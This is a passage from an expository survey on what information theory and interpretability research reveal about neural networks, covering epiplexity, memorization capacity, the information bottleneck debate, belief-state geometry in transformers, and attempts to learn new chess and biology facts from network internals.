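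Qiu and colleagues found that language models trained on the usual amount of data for their size compress to about 1 bit per weight. Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even with about a hundred times as many weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

### Automata, chess games and pictures

Finzi and colleagues tried their measure on *cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Transformers had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later, in a dataset of 100 million tokens. They did this for three of the 256 possible rules:

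| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats regularly | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Hardly falls | Almost none | Maximal |
| 54 | Partly predictable patterns | Falls slowly | High | Medium |

The programs that generate the three datasets are almost the same length and do the same amount of computing, so neither Kolmogorov complexity nor computing time explains the difference.

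In another experiment with rule 54, the epiplexity rose as the researchers allowed more computing, then dropped abruptly. The drop came when it became worthwhile to use a model that wrote out intermediate steps instead of jumping to the answer. This model had probably learned the simple rule, while the others had to learn many patterns as shortcuts. High epiplexity can therefore mean that an observer has missed a simpler explanation that takes longer to compute, like an astronomer who has learned a long list of planetary patterns but not Newton's laws.

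Finzi and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens of chess games to test the effect of order. In one version, each game's moves came before the final position, which follows from them mechanically. In the other, the position came first, and the model had to predict moves that could have led to it. At larger computing budgets, putting the position first made the data harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. They then trained both models on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The models did equally well at chess puzzles, but the one trained with positions first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. That fits the idea that it had learned more about positions, though two tasks are not much evidence.

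Finzi and colleagues compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small pictures, and found the most epiplexity in text and the least in pictures. The pictures contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. The researchers suggest that training on text helps with so many other tasks because text has more epiplexity.

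They also derived a formula for larger datasets from published measurements of how loss falls with more data. For a trillion tokens and unlimited computing, it gives about 90 billion bits for text and 5 billion for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. If another network first converts the pictures into a 32-by-32 grid of more abstract codes, the figure for pictures rises to about 14 billion. The comparison therefore depends on how the pictures are presented as well as on their content.

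### Bits per parameter

Random strings have almost no epiplexity, but a network can still memorise them if it trains on them often enough. Researchers measure how much a network can store by training it on random data, which has no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memory. They usually give the result in bits per *parameter*, which is another name for a weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A choice among 2,048 options takes 11 bits, so each string contains 704 bits. They measured

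stored bits = entropy of the strings − bits needed to encode them with the trained network's help

As the number of strings grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off. One network with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across networks, the average was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the networks did not use most of the added precision for memory.

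In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li published an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), they derived it from synthetic facts. A fact is harder to store usefully than a random string because the network has to link a name to the right details and also learn the form of the sentences. Morris and colleagues say the earlier estimate also relied on reducing the precision of the weights. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, and training may not find the best way to store either kind of data.

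Later figures vary even more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a trained language model. The adapter study also shows how much the result can depend on the scoring. In one run, training reduced the number of bits needed to encode new random strings from 1,068 to about 840, so the adapter had learned something about random tokens in general. But it encoded no training string in fewer than 704 bits within the time allowed, so its score was zero.

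Capacity varies between networks, but even a rough figure is useful. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage for each token. The 3.6-bit figure comes from networks with at most 20 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. But even if the true capacity were several times higher, the model couldn't have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text. In tests on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that networks memorised individual passages until they were nearly full. When the training data exceeded their capacity, the networks memorised less and relied more on patterns that also applied to new text.

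### New theory or old tools?

Morris and colleagues used information theory to measure capacity. They applied Shannon's entropy and a standard link between prediction and compression, and their findings are about transformers.

Epiplexity has a better claim to be an advance, though many of the ideas behind it are old. Researchers in the 1980s defined *sophistication*, which separates structure from randomness for an observer with unlimited time, and cryptographers defined forms of entropy for observers with limited time. Finzi and colleagues combined the two ideas and proved theorems that apply to any observer with limited time, whether or not it is a neural network. Thermodynamics grew out of work on steam engines in a similar way, on a larger scale. But the idea of epiplexity came from how networks behave in training, and finding it didn't require looking inside one.

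The proven results are still much weaker than the experimental ones. Finzi and colleagues proved that the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the dataset's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, and their measurements suggest real data contain far more structure than that. They also haven't proved that the Game of Life, the cellular automaton they use to illustrate emergence, meets their definition of it.

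A more practical objection is that the measured value depends on the learner. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out that the loss-curve method treats a model as simple if a network learns it quickly. But a network may also learn slowly because its training is poorly set up. If the loss in the earlier example had taken 2 million tokens to fall evenly from 10 to 4, the estimate would double to 6 million bits, even if the finished network were no better. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for the model size and training settings that give the shortest total description. But they search only among transformers trained in a standard way, while the definition covers all possible programs. They think the remaining errors are too small to change the order of datasets whose measured values are far apart. That is reasonable for text and pictures, but harder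 to rely on when the values are close.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, accept this dependence and include the training algorithm in the definition of a closely related measure. They subtract the finished network's loss on new data, so that memorising random labels doesn't count as learning. Their measure can be negative if training makes a network worse at predicting new data. The teacher-and-student code, by contrast, only gets longer, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it still counts what the student learned early and later forgot.

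Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse once the observer has the simulator's code. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring how much epiplexity a system gains per joule of energy, but warn that the results depend on the benchmark and are comparable only under the same stated conventions.

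The definition of epiplexity includes the observer on purpose, so this dependence doesn't make the measure arbitrary. But a statement like "this dataset contains 3 million bits of structure" is incomplete without a time limit and, in practice, a type of network and a training method. The number also doesn't indicate what the structure is about. Three million bits could describe English grammar or chess openings, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a great deal of structure that doesn't help with a particular task.

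## What do networks keep and what do they discard?

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in a dataset, but it doesn't identify which parts of an input a network keeps. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs could discard all information about the sofa behind the animal and still get every label right. The information theorist Naftali Tishby thought that discarding such information was central to how networks learn.

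### The information bottleneck

In 1999 Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek wrote the trade-off between remembering and predicting as a formula. Let X be the input, Y the thing to predict from it, and Z a representation of the input. The best representation is the one that minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

where I stands for mutual information. The first term is the number of bits that Z keeps about the input, which counts as a cost. The second is the number of bits that Z reveals about the target, which counts as a benefit. β sets how many bits of memory a bit of prediction is worth. This trade-off is the *information bottleneck*.

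Suppose you draw a card from a pack of 52, and someone who sees only your notes has to say whether it is red or black. With β set to 3, the options score as follows:

| What the notes record | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact card | 5.7 bits | 1 bit | 2.7 |
| The suit | 2 bits | 1 bit | −1 |
| The colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | −2 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Writing only the colour is best, because the rest of the card doesn't help with the task. If β were below 1, writing nothing would be better.

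In most tasks, the input only makes some targets more likely than others, and each additional bit a representation keeps about the input tends to reveal less about the target than the one before. For any amount of information a representation keeps about the input, there is a limit to how much it can reveal about the target. These limits form a curve called the *bottleneck bound*, and a representation on the curve is optimally compressed.

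### Fitting, then compressing

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities during training. Their networks had a few small layers and sorted 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. Each neuron used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

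Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases in training. For a few hundred rounds, the layers gained information about the labels. Then, for thousands of rounds, the layers slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness in training, since each adjustment of the weights uses only a sample of the examples. They believed that this compression was largely why networks do well on new data. They also thought that individual neurons were practically meaningless, because many different networks ended up with the same amounts of information about the input and the labels.

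Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested these claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal et al., 2019), first presented in 2018, and found that none held in general. They reproduced the two phases with tanh, but the compression disappeared in layers that used the more common function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A single tanh neuron shows why. While its incoming weight is tiny, all its activations are close to zero and fall into a few middle bins, so the bin reveals little about the input. As the weight grows, the activations spread out, and the bin can reveal up to 4.9 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 30). If the weight becomes very large, nearly all activations fall into the two end bins, near −1 and 1, which leaves about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the estimate rises and then falls. The other function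 has no upper limit, so large activations don't pile up in a top bin.

Randomness wasn't the main cause of compression either, since tanh networks compressed about as much when every adjustment used all the examples. Some networks did well on new data without ever compressing, and some that compressed did badly. Part of Tishby's idea held up, because when Saxe and colleagues included inputs that were irrelevant to the task, the networks lost information about those inputs. But this happened while they were learning the task, not in a later phase, and their total information about the input could still go up.

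### Twelve bits before and after

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, raised a more basic problem. In a tanh network, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, though the difference may be only in the tenth decimal place, so the input can be worked out from the exact activations. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true mutual information between input and activations is therefore 12 bits both before and after training. For inputs that vary continuously, it is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the measured rise and fall flattened out towards 12 bits.

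So the earlier experiments couldn't have detected a loss of information. They had detected clustering, as inputs with the same label moved closer together in latent space and began to share bins. The result still shows how networks change the format of information about their inputs, but not how much of it they keep.

Goldfeld and colleagues proposed adding a little random noise to every neuron, both during and after training. The noise actually erases small differences between activations, so mutual information depends on the network rather than on the researcher's choice of bins. Small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy in a network that classified handwritten digits, which made about 50 errors without noise and 50 or 51 with it. In these noisy networks, information about the input sometimes fell during training, but it always tracked how tightly the activations clustered.

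The drawback is that the estimate requires many samples. For one small network, their theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee reasonable accuracy, and they used 4 million after checking that the result was stable. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) calls estimating mutual information from high-dimensional data notoriously difficult, and the layers of language models have thousands of dimensions.

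According to Bernstein Network's *Looking deep into the Network* (2023), another group, in Göttingen, measured how a digit-recognition network spreads information among its neurons. They found that it used fewer neurons in later layers, and fewer as training went on. This fits the idea that training makes information easier to read.

### Language models as lossy compression

A JPEG file is smaller than the original photograph partly because it leaves out subtle variations in colour that people hardly notice. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model also leaves out some of the detail in its training text, and that the two phases appear in large models after all.

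They needed an estimate that was practical to compute for models with billions of weights. For each token in 10,000 web texts, they took the activations at every layer and kept only their direction in latent space. They compared that direction with 100 random reference directions and gave each reference a share of the token, with larger shares for closer ones. Adding up the shares over all tokens shows how evenly the model uses the available directions, which they expressed as an entropy between 0 and 1. They then repeated this for each distinct token, for example using only the occurrences of "dog". If the activations for "dog" all point roughly the same way, while those for the whole text point in many directions, the direction carries a lot of information about the token.

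The estimate of I(X;Z), called *complexity*, is the overall entropy of the activations minus their average entropy for single tokens. Grouping the activations by the next token instead of the current one gives an estimate of I(Z;Y), called *expressivity*. Groups of two, three and four tokens were also used.

In OLMo2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers released copies saved throughout training, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Roughly when the model's loss began to level off, complexity started to fall slowly and kept falling for most of training, while expressivity stayed high. With groups of three or four tokens, both fell in this second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this is because what comes before and what comes after look much alike in running text, so a model can't easily compress one without the other.

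The 32-billion-weight version followed the same path. The 1-billion-weight version went through the first phase, then wandered and drifted slowly away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion weights have difficulty compressing, but in their appendix, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights did compress, while one with 6.9 billion was still in the first phase when training ended. The Pythia models had trained on less than a tenth as much text as the small OLMo2 model. As Conklin and colleagues suggest, the size a model needs probably depends on how much text it has to compress, so 7 billion isn't a general threshold.

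The researchers also compared finished models from several developers (the paper gives the number of model families as five in one place and six in another). These models clustered near the bound. Across 47 of them, the ratio of expressivity to complexity had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, while expressivity alone had almost none. The ratio didn't predict how well models followed precise instructions, but the amount of information their activations contained about whether people had preferred an answer did.

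### Are the old objections met?

Saxe's explanation for the two phases probably doesn't apply here. The method ignores the length of the activations, so they can't pile up in end bins just because the weights have grown.

Goldfeld's objection still applies. The 100 reference directions act as bins with soft edges, and they belong to the measurement, not to the model. If the exact activations identify the text that produced them, they still contain the token's identity. Training changed how well the token can be distinguished at a coarse resolution. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases with 50 reference directions and with other texts, so the pattern is fairly robust, but these checks don't show that the model discards information rather than clustering its activations.

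The claim that compression is "optimal" is weaker still. The true bound was too hard to compute for a large model's vocabulary, so Conklin and colleagues used the line where complexity equals expressivity instead. A representation can't cross that line if all its information about Y comes from X. But in their measurements X is at most four tokens, while the activations depend on hundreds of earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens also help predict what comes next, so a model could cross the line, and being near it doesn't prove that the model has kept only the information needed for prediction.

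Another problem is that many four-token sequences occur only once in the sample, so each forms a group of one, which looks perfectly clustered whatever the model has learned. This pushes complexity and expressivity towards the same maximum, and their ratio towards 1. A shuffled baseline like the one Gröger and colleagues used for similarity scores would show how much of the apparent optimality comes from this effect. The correlation of 0.52 comes from the single-token results, which are less affected. So large models do seem to reorganise their activations in two phases, and the outcome is related to their ability, but the theory's explanation of that link remains unproven.

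### Do people compress less than language models?

Human categories also discard information. Calling something a bird leaves out whether it is a robin or a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used the bottleneck idea to compare people's categories with those of more than 40 language models.

The human data came from classic experiments that Eleanor Rosch published in 1973 and 1975 and that Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg published in 1978. Participants rated how typical each item was of its category. Together, the experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds. People consider a robin a very typical bird, for instance, and an orange a more typical fruit than a squash.

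Shani and colleagues sorted each model's vectors for the items with *k-means*, a standard method for grouping points into a chosen number of compact clusters. The clusters' overlap with the human categories scored about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, and word vectors from the early 2010s did about as well as recent models.

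If a model's vectors reflected typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. The information may still be present, because closeness to the category's name is only one way to look for it. Grand and colleagues got much better agreement with human ratings of size or danger by drawing a separate line through the vector space for each property.

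For the main comparison, Shani and colleagues scored each set of categories with

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category)

where C is the category and β was 1. The first term is the number of bits that the category reveals about which item it is. With 48 items in eight equal categories, knowing the category narrows 48 possibilities to six, which is 3 bits. Merging categories lowers this term, but it raises the second one, since the items in a category become more varied. A low L means that the categories are both few and compact.

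The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance and support flexible reasoning.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because it favoured the models. The second term measures distances in the model's own latent space, and k-means chooses clusters that keep those distances small. Categories from any other source, human or not, will almost certainly score worse. To find out how compact human concepts are, researchers would have to measure distances in a space built from people's judgements of similarity.

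However, in 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the information bottleneck to colour names in different languages and found that these naming systems compress efficiently. What counts as wasteful depends on what the categories are for, and Shani and colleagues' formula doesn't include a Y, which would represent what people use their categories to predict. The first two findings are safer. Text contains enough information to recover roughly where people draw the boundaries between everyday categories, and the models' vectors don't arrange the items within a category by how typical people find them.

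### What an ideal predictor has to remember

The bottleneck does not settle what a network should keep, because nobody can calculate the answer for natural language. For small artificial "languages", researchers can work out exactly what a perfect predictor would need to keep, then check whether a network keeps it.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a simple example. A machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this cycle forever. It has three hidden states, which stand for the three places in the cycle. An observer who sees only the digits, and starts at an unknown place, has to work out which state the machine is in. The observer's *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state, given the digits so far. Each new digit changes it by the following rule:

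new probability of a state = (probability of printing this digit and moving to that state) ÷ (probability of printing this digit)

At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1. It could be the fixed 1, which has a probability of 1/3, or the random digit coming up 1, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The total is 1/2. Dividing by it gives a probability of 2/3 that the digit was the fixed 1, so that a random digit comes next, and 1/3 that it was the random one, so that the fixed 0 comes next. Carrying on in the same way gives these beliefs:

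| Digits so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same belief, so a predictor can discard the difference between those sequences. It must keep the difference between "1, 0" and "0, 1", however. After either sequence, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if it is 0, the digit after it will certainly be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only its prediction for the next digit would lose this difference and make mistakes one step later.

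*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines the belief state as a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past would, so the belief state is a kind of perfect bottleneck.

### Finding the triangle

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one hidden state, and the centre stands for complete uncertainty. For some machines, the points representing an ideal observer's successive beliefs form an intricate pattern. Shai and colleagues chose a machine with three hidden states and three symbols, for which the pattern is a *fractal*, meaning that it repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

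They trained a small transformer to predict the machine's next symbol, without giving it any information about the hidden states. For every possible input, they calculated the ideal belief and recorded the 64 activations in the network's last layer. Then they trained a linear probe to predict the belief from the activations. When they plotted the probe's predictions in the triangle, the fractal appeared.

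Shai and colleagues ran several checks on this result. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they trained the probe on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

For this machine, different beliefs generally lead to different predictions of the next symbol, so the network might have stored only its predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore tried a second machine, which prints two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). The network had kept distinctions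 that matter only for later predictions. These distinctions were spread over several layers, and the last layer alone didn't contain them all.

This is a rare case in which a theory predicted a complicated shape inside a network before anyone looked. The theory, *computational mechanics*, comes from physicists' work on how predictable chaotic systems are, so this result used information theory to explain a network more than it advanced information theory. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks, as one would expect if it comes from the task. But Shai and colleagues didn't intervene on the beliefs, so they didn't show how the network updates or uses them. The task alone doesn't guarantee the triangle either, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves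 the three-bit problem perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### From toy machines to text

Real text depends on many hidden things at once, such as the topic, the tense and who is speaking. The number of combinations grows too fast for any network to track a probability for each one. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. After training, the transformers used about 10, even when they had room for all 242.

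Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are independent given the tokens the observer has seen. When the researchers linked the processes, separate tracking did lose information. The networks still tracked them separately at first, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and later added dimensions to represent the links. It would be worth testing whether people also tend to split the world into parts, even where the parts are connected.

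In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used more realistic language by hiding a variable in ordinary prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short texts while Jerpelea steered it with one of eight unrelated features at a time. The hidden variable was the active feature, which occasionally switched to one of its neighbours on an imaginary ring. A small transformer trained on these texts learned to track the variable, and a linear probe recovered 49% of the variation in the ideal beliefs about it. The figure was 41% for a second transformer, trained on texts where the feature could switch to any of the others, so most of the first transformer's success didn't depend on learning the ring's order.

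In the first transformer, the average activations for the eight states lay partly on a circle. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the states' true order fitted best, though it did not stand out in the second transformer. Language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle. This experiment suggests that such shapes may come from the order in which a concept's values tend to follow one another in text.

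Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is thinner. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models' estimates about series of numbers lie on curved surfaces, but doesn't show this for other kinds of text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

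One of the five seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Pushing the activations towards a corner changed the model's writing to match 42% of the time, but the same procedure worked up to 36% of the time with the random groups. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Shai and colleagues could compare the network's beliefs with the correct ones because they knew the hidden states of their toy machines. Nobody has a list of the hidden states of English, so the correct beliefs can't be calculated for a language model.

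## Have people learned new facts from the inside of a network?

Shai and colleagues knew which fractal to look for in their transformer, and Nanda's team recognised trigonometry that people had used for centuries. Both groups learned something new about networks, but nothing new about probability or arithmetic. Finding a previously unknown fact about the world by looking inside a network would be more impressive.

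Many reported AI discoveries come from a network's output rather than its inside. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, surprised commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with its 37th move in the second game of their match. Go players learned from that move by watching the board. Hall and Vold argue in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns* that people should treat such programs as teachers and study how they win. Similarly, in biology, King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that AlphaFold's database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which anyone can use without knowing how the network arrived at them.

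Researchers also find things inside networks that people already knew. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probes recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. That is good evidence that the concepts help with winning and aren't just human habits. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or just familiar ideas in a form that the probes couldn't read.

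### Looking for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find new chess concepts and teach them to people. They assumed that a concept is a direction in latent space, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests.

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it selected with lines it searched and rejected. If a plan is based on a concept, then at every step the activations should lie further along the concept's direction in the selected line than in a rejected one. If the plan is to avoid something, the reverse should hold. The researchers looked for directions that met this condition while using as few of a layer's activations as possible.

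The researchers concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's games seemed richer than human ones. In one, the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games, although AlphaZero's positions themselves were no more varied than the grandmasters'. To find concepts AlphaZero had learned near the end of training, the researchers also used only positions where two late versions of it disagreed about the best move.

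Most of the directions they found were useless or familiar, so they applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. As a control, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less.

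The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The filter is only a rough test of novelty, because a concept that some players know could pass if it is rare in the sample of human games.

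### Four grandmasters

The students were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

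| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (roughly, how far chance would typically move the average) of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than double that minimum, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept.

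A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control like the one for the AI student. Any set of AlphaZero's puzzles might have helped them by prompting them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. The researchers used the network's interior to choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters saw only moves, which are output. Without a group that studied randomly chosen puzzles, we can't tell how much choosing them this way contributed.

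One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. White can later come out ahead by giving up the queen (conventionally worth 9 points) for a knight and a bishop (6 together), a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn hadn't moved.

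A second puzzle for this concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use an opponent's tactical weaknesses for long-term gain, but concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called one of the ideas useful but "not natural". The grandmasters therefore probably gained some skill, and information from inside the network may have helped, but nobody can yet state what they learned as a new principle of chess.

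### Proteins and genomes

Biologists have more to gain from this approach, because networks can train on far more proteins and genomes than anyone could study. ESMC is a language model for proteins that reads chains of amino acids instead of words. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break ESMC's activations into 16,384 features, and AI agents described each one. Nearly 3,000 features relate to the places where other molecules attach to a protein, and more than 1,000 to the chemical reactions the protein speeds up.

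Over 98% of the features fall into eleven categories already familiar to biologists. The list is therefore a useful index to the model but a poor record of discoveries. An AI agent trained on existing biology will probably describe an unfamiliar feature as the closest known concept.

Comparing features with a catalogue of known answers has the same limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compares 8,192 features of a DNA model with known sites on human chromosome 14 where proteins attach and control genes. A match confirms that the model has learned something already known, while a feature without a match could represent a new kind of site, be an artifact of the autoencoder, or have no particular meaning. Only further experiments could show which. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that offers a similar tool, describes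 it as a first step rather than "a fully validated tool for biological discovery".

Other researchers have tested one feature of Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute with up to 40 billion weights. The feature responds to *prophages*, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Biologists already knew about prophages, but a reliable detector might find unknown examples. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, the feature identified prophages clearly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier based on Evo 2. These results partly confirm that the feature is a rediscovery of a known concept. Goodfire, which worked with Arc on interpreting Evo 2, says its attempts to steer the model's DNA output with such features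 are still at an early stage.

### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

The strongest candidate for a new fact comes from Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Blood contains short fragments of DNA released by dying cells. The company Prima Mente had trained a model, Pleiades, on human DNA, then used its activations to train a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

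Goodfire expected the classifier to rely on *methylation*, chemical marks on DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease. Probes could recover both methylation and the length of each fragment from the activations. To find out which the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated each feature's contribution to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

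Goodfire then tested the idea without the network, by building simple statistical models from measurements of the fragments and trying them on 25 people from a separate study. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measurements | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
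| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Cancer researchers already use fragment length, but Goodfire found no earlier work that had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's, so its link to the disease seems to be new. The model with all three kinds of measurement scored only 0.51 on a dataset for Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it isn't just detecting general brain damage.

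The evidence is still thin. With only 25 people, the intervals are so wide that fragment length may not be better than methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could also differ between patients and healthy people because of how their blood was collected or processed. It describes the work as an early proof of concept and says tests on larger groups are under way. No other team has confirmed the result. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page nevertheless calls it the first major finding in natural science from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. "Major" seems premature, but Goodfire followed the right procedure by getting a hypothesis from inside a network and then testing it on people, using measurements that anyone can make.

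### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

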